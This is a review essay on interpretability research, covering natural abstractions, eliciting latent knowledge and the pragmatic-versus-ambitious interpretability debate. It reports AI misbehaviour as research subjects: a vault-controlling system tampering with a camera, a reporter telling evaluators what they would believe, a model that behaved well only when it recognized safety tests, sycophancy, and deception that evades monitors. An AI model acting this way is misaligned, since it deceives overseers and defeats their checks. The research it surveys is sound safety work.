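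He wants definitions of this quality for the things networks represent. A convincing definition of "dog" would be calculable from a detailed simulation of a scene, without human labels, and would still match people's considered judgement about odd cases such as porcelain dogs.

### Wentworth's requirements

Wentworth asks first for tools that keep working when the architecture, the training method or the network's own concepts change. Features do sometimes recur across architectures, and Olah and colleagues show curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well as InceptionV1. The tools carried over less easily, since researchers needed a different method to trace curves in vision transformers. Wentworth hopes for "selection theorems", proofs that training or evolution favours certain structures across a wide range of systems. A more modest success would be a method developed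 on one kind of network that predicts the results of interventions equally well on a new kind, without adjustment.

Wentworth also wants a robust tie between internal structures and real things, or mathematical ones such as a search process. The activation has to match a real property, and the researcher's word for it has to match that same property. A neuron might follow "furry object with a snout" perfectly, for example, while the researcher mislabels it "dog". Several loosely correlated tests wouldn't be enough for Wentworth. To meet this requirement, researchers would have to predict in advance which unfamiliar scenes the neuron gets wrong, and check the predictions against a record of the scenes themselves.

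Wentworth's remaining requirement is assurance that no important computation bypasses the interpreted parts. Suppose a network's output is `max(a, b)`, and `b` is 0 in every test. Researchers could interpret `a` correctly, monitor it and still miss a harmful output that comes from `b`. Wentworth thinks natural concepts would help, because they summarize all the information that matters at a distance, so a network gains nothing from using others. That seems too strong, since a network can benefit from local details, such as a watermark that happens to accompany one category of photograph. Better evidence would be an experiment in which disabling everything outside the interpretation didn't change the network's behaviour, even on inputs chosen to activate hidden pathways.

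Wentworth adds that someone who understands each of 100 parts may still not understand the system they form. He argues that if understanding the parts were enough, people would already understand neural networks, since a single neuron is very simple. His argument shows that knowing each neuron's arithmetic isn't enough, but circuit research also studies what the neurons respond to and how they connect. Olah and colleagues expect that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits. The hand-built curve detector supports this expectation across five layers. To support it for a whole network, researchers would have to describe the parts separately, replace them all with their descriptions at once, and find that the network still worked.

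### Natural abstractions

As a remedy, Wentworth proposes studying the environment as well as the network. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world leads many different minds and machines to use the same concepts.

The standard example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their motion. If each collision only doubled it, 40 collisions would multiply it by about a trillion. Details of the starting positions soon become useless for prediction, while the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box remain useful. This limit comes from the gas itself, so it applies equally to a human, an alien and a neural network.

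Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into mathematics. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. For two observations X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is "natural" if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ give no further information about each other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
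- Redundancy: either observation alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are small patches from a photograph of a bicycle, which is red or blue with equal probability. Each patch shows the paint colour and, independently with probability ½, a scratch. Here are three candidates for Λ:

| Candidate | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The bicycle's colour | Yes | Yes |
| The colour, and whether patch 1 has a scratch | Yes | No, because patch 2 doesn't show patch 1's scratch |
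| A constant that carries no information | No, because the patches still share a colour | Yes |

Only the colour meets both conditions. Now suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the patches, and each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses:

Λ_Alice = g(Λ_Bob)

This is because Bob's latent has to capture everything the two patches share, including Alice's latent, which can be read from either patch. If Bob uses the colour and the scratch on patch 1, he can recover Alice's latent by ignoring the scratch.

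The converse also holds. Bob could use the whole of patch 1 as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation. A translation is then guaranteed only if Alice's latent can be read from patch 1 alone. The same argument applies to patch 2, so her latent must be readable from either patch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem still applies with small errors. In one example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's majority. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

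Natural latents don't always exist. If two fair coins agree 75% of the time, all four combinations can occur, so the only property that can be read with certainty from each coin alone is a constant, which wouldn't explain why the coins tend to agree.

A more serious limitation for interpretability is that the theorem puts no bound on how complicated g can be. Bob's latent could be a complete list of the pixels in patch 1. The theorem would then guarantee only that the colour is some function of the pixels, which we already knew. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Similarly, a researcher would still have to find the variable in the network.

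### What the theory doesn't yet cover

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) describes natural latents as a starting point for solving the problem. He divides the remaining work between physical systems and minds, a category that includes neural networks.

The work on physical systems is further along. Natural latents indicate what information has to pass between distant parts of a system, but they reveal much less about the form it should take. They can suggest that temperature and volume belong in a law about gases, but not what the law is. Researchers also don't know how to generate realistic fine detail from a high-level summary.

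Wentworth calls the work on minds "much more wide open". He wants to know how training stores patterns from the environment in a network, without having to know the patterns in advance. Researchers could then discover natural concepts by examining trained networks. He lists several mathematical tools that may help but says that none of them addresses the core of the problem. By his account, then, researchers can't yet use the theory to work out where to look in InceptionV1 for the concept of a dog.

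Readers of the update objected to the programme itself. One argued that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, so they wouldn't necessarily be natural to an AI. The same reader thought Wentworth had moved too quickly from a few examples to a general theory, and had grouped particular objects with categories such as "tree".

Another reader questioned whether simple diagrams reveal much about nature. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need too many arrows for a person to follow. If people draw only the diagrams they can understand, the simplicity of those diagrams is weak evidence that the world divides into such simple parts.

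A third objection was that ordinary training improves a network in small steps, so it may never find a solution whose 1,000 pieces are useless until all are in place. Training can more easily find a solution if smaller groups of its pieces help on their own. So two networks in the same environment could develop different concepts because they learned in a different order.

Researchers could test the hypothesis without settling all this. They could calculate a natural latent from a physical simulation, such as the temperature of a simulated gas, before training any networks on the simulation. If the theory then predicted how several different architectures would store the temperature, and interventions confirmed the predictions, the result would connect the two sides of the problem in at least one case.

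### What the network knows and what people would believe

A related difficulty arises when people want to learn something from a network but can't check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera will show after each one, and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

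Some sequences might look good because they tamper with the camera. The network has to account for the tampering to predict the video correctly, so its internal variables should reflect it. The researchers therefore add a second output, called a reporter, which uses those variables to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough that people know the answer.

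Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the network's own variables into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions:

| Situation | Camera shows the diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| An obvious theft | No | "No" | "No" |
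| A theft with undetectable tampering | Yes | "No" | "Yes" |

People can answer reliably only for the first two rows, where the reporters agree, so both reporters have the same training error. If people make mistakes in the training data, the human simulator gets a lower training error because it copies those mistakes.

The problem also affects probes. A probe trained on human labels might find a direction that represents whether the diamond is there, or one that represents whether a person would think it is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that language models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it, including directions related to truth that researchers found without labels. This evidence makes it plausible that models have knowledge to elicit, but it doesn't show that such a direction would follow the truth where people are systematically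 fooled.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training can't guarantee an honest system if the feedback depends only on what the system does. Even if all the feedback is correct, training might instead produce a system that gives the answers its evaluators would accept. In their main example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they can't reward it for true answers about sunshine.

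The theorem only rules out certainty, so honest systems might still be common in practice. It also doesn't cover methods that examine the network's internal variables, so it is both a warning and an argument for interpretability. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that penalizes a reporter if its activations help another model predict what people will believe. But people are right in the easy cases, so an honest reporter's activations would help predict their beliefs there, and the strategy would penalize it too.

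*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposes doing without the reporter, because if researchers could read everything a system represents about the world, they could look up the diamond directly. It relies on natural abstractions to make this feasible, and concedes that the evidence from existing models is mixed. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model answered questions about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. A model that stored all its facts about Rome in one place should have done both.

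Researchers could run a small test of elicitation on Othello-GPT. They could take labels from a simulated player who always overlooks diagonal flips, and train a probe only on positions where this player gets the board right. On the other positions, the probe's outputs would show whether it had learned the true board or the player's mistaken one. Success would be encouraging, but Christiano and colleagues want a strategy for which nobody can think of a plausible failure case.

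### The case for small claims

In 2020, Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to a science whose researchers have not yet agreed on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks, and others wanted studies of whether explanations help users. Olah and colleagues recommended that researchers follow natural science and make claims about a particular network that an experiment could prove false. They thought researchers could do this before anyone had a theory of what concepts are.

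That is easier for a small circuit, whose weights researchers can edit, than for a whole model. They acknowledged that claims about circuits cover much less than the model's overall behaviour, but hoped that many small claims could eventually support larger ones. They also pointed out that microscopes attracted little interest for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published his drawings, which included the first picture of a cell. The drawings were a qualitative result and did not rest on a theory of cells.

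Wentworth shares more of this outlook than his criticism suggests. He once thought evolved systems were too complicated to understand, but Uri Alon's book on biological circuits helped change his mind. He credits Olah with expecting the same kind of understandable structure in neural networks when most people didn't. They disagree about whether careful observation will lead to the missing definitions or whether someone has to work them out separately.

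The evidence from curve detectors supports Olah's position for properties of the image itself, because "curve" was precise enough to test without a theory of concepts. It provides less support for concepts such as "dog" or "deception".

### How much of a model needs explaining?

Small claims, such as a label for one neuron, can also leave out what matters. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one researcher doubted that "French neuron" was the right description of a neuron that fires on French text. A model may have several such neurons, and they can't all be doing the same job, so the label may miss much of what makes each one useful.

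A common way to measure this is to replace a component with its explanation and see how much of the model's performance survives:

share explained = (L_removed − L_explained) / (L_removed − L_original)

An explanation of a component can be scored by comparing the model's average error when the component is removed, replaced by its explanation, or left alone. If those errors were 7, 2.5 and 2, removing the component would raise the error by 5, and using the explanation instead would avoid 4.5 of that increase, so the explanation would account for 90% of the component's effect. One attention head in GPT-2 Small reduces the repetition of earlier words. A general explanation of this head accounted for 77% of its effect, and a more specific one accounted for 30 to 40%.

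The sceptics in the dialogue applied the same measure to whole models. A small, old model already achieves most of a large model's score, since both know basic grammar. An explanation that covers 90% of a large model might therefore describe only the abilities it shares with a small one. The sceptics estimated that losing 2% on this measure would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5, and suggested a threshold of about 99% for explanations.

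Their opponent replied that larger models do better mainly in a few crucial places, so an explanation could cover those places without reaching 99% overall. Some of the measured loss may also come from the replacement disturbing the rest of the network. These are reasonable objections to a fixed threshold, but researchers would still have to show that their explanation covers the crucial places. One participant proposed testing this directly by adding an explanation derived from a large model to a small one and checking whether the small model gains most of the missing ability.

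### Ambitious and pragmatic aims

In late 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the field's progress, including the team's own, had disappointed them. Sparse autoencoders still left substantial errors, and networks often compensate for a disabled component, which makes interventions hard to interpret. The team now chooses a practical safety problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

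The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company found that the model's rate of misbehaviour in existing safety tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. When researchers calculated a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. Nobody had a full account of how the model recognized tests, and sparse autoencoders didn't produce a better direction.

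This is good evidence that an approximate label can be useful, but it doesn't establish exactly what the direction represents. The DeepMind team warns that an apparent success of this kind may be a side effect of the intervention. The team's better answer to Wentworth is to create the missing ground truth. In one study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to find it. Success can be judged against a known answer, although a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

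Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) also emphasizes practical uses, such as debugging. Before OpenAI released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT, testers reported that it felt off. Goodfire argues that better tools might have traced that impression to a cause inside the model. For debugging, a label would only need to be accurate enough to guide engineers toward the cause, since they could test the repaired model afterwards.

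Goodfire also recommends scientific models as a source of ground truth. Its researchers recovered species' places on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Biologists have a tree that doesn't come from the network, but they build such trees largely by comparing DNA, so the tree may be closer to a property of the model's input than it first appears.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, gives his personal opinion in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, where he defends the older goal of full understanding. He compares partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. Such a fix may hold, but nobody knows when it will fail. Future systems will probably differ from current ones, so he expects an understanding of why a method works to stay useful longer than the method alone.

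Gao's evidence is that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers explained how a model completes sentences about two named people with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and the behaviour survives when they replace everything else in the network with its average activation. However, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that the team trained new models to be easier to trace, so the results don't yet show that ordinary models contain such simple circuits. Gao also writes that neurons chosen at random from the new models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

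Gao concedes that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest available tests. He sees this as a reason to keep going, because researchers can measure progress by passing gradually stricter tests. One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable, because answering even one question with certainty requires proof that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The reader treats Wentworth's worry about computation that bypasses the interpreted parts as a reason to give up the goal.

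*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attributes the dispute to the lack of an agreed definition of success. That explains part of it, but the two sides also disagree about what will happen when people rely on imperfect labels. A deception monitor can be useful as long as its errors are unrelated to the network's training. If developers train the network to satisfy the monitor, they also reward deception that the monitor misses. The DeepMind team acknowledges this risk and gives the example of a lie detector that passes its benchmark by catching only explicit admissions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly warns that if results on practical tasks decide which research survives, methods that improve understanding may lose out to methods that only improve the score.

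Each side has named or implied a result that would strengthen its case. Gao suggests a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, a 2018 language model. It would need to pass tests that every current method fails. The pragmatic approach would gain most from a monitor that kept working on later models, including models whose training created an incentive to evade it.
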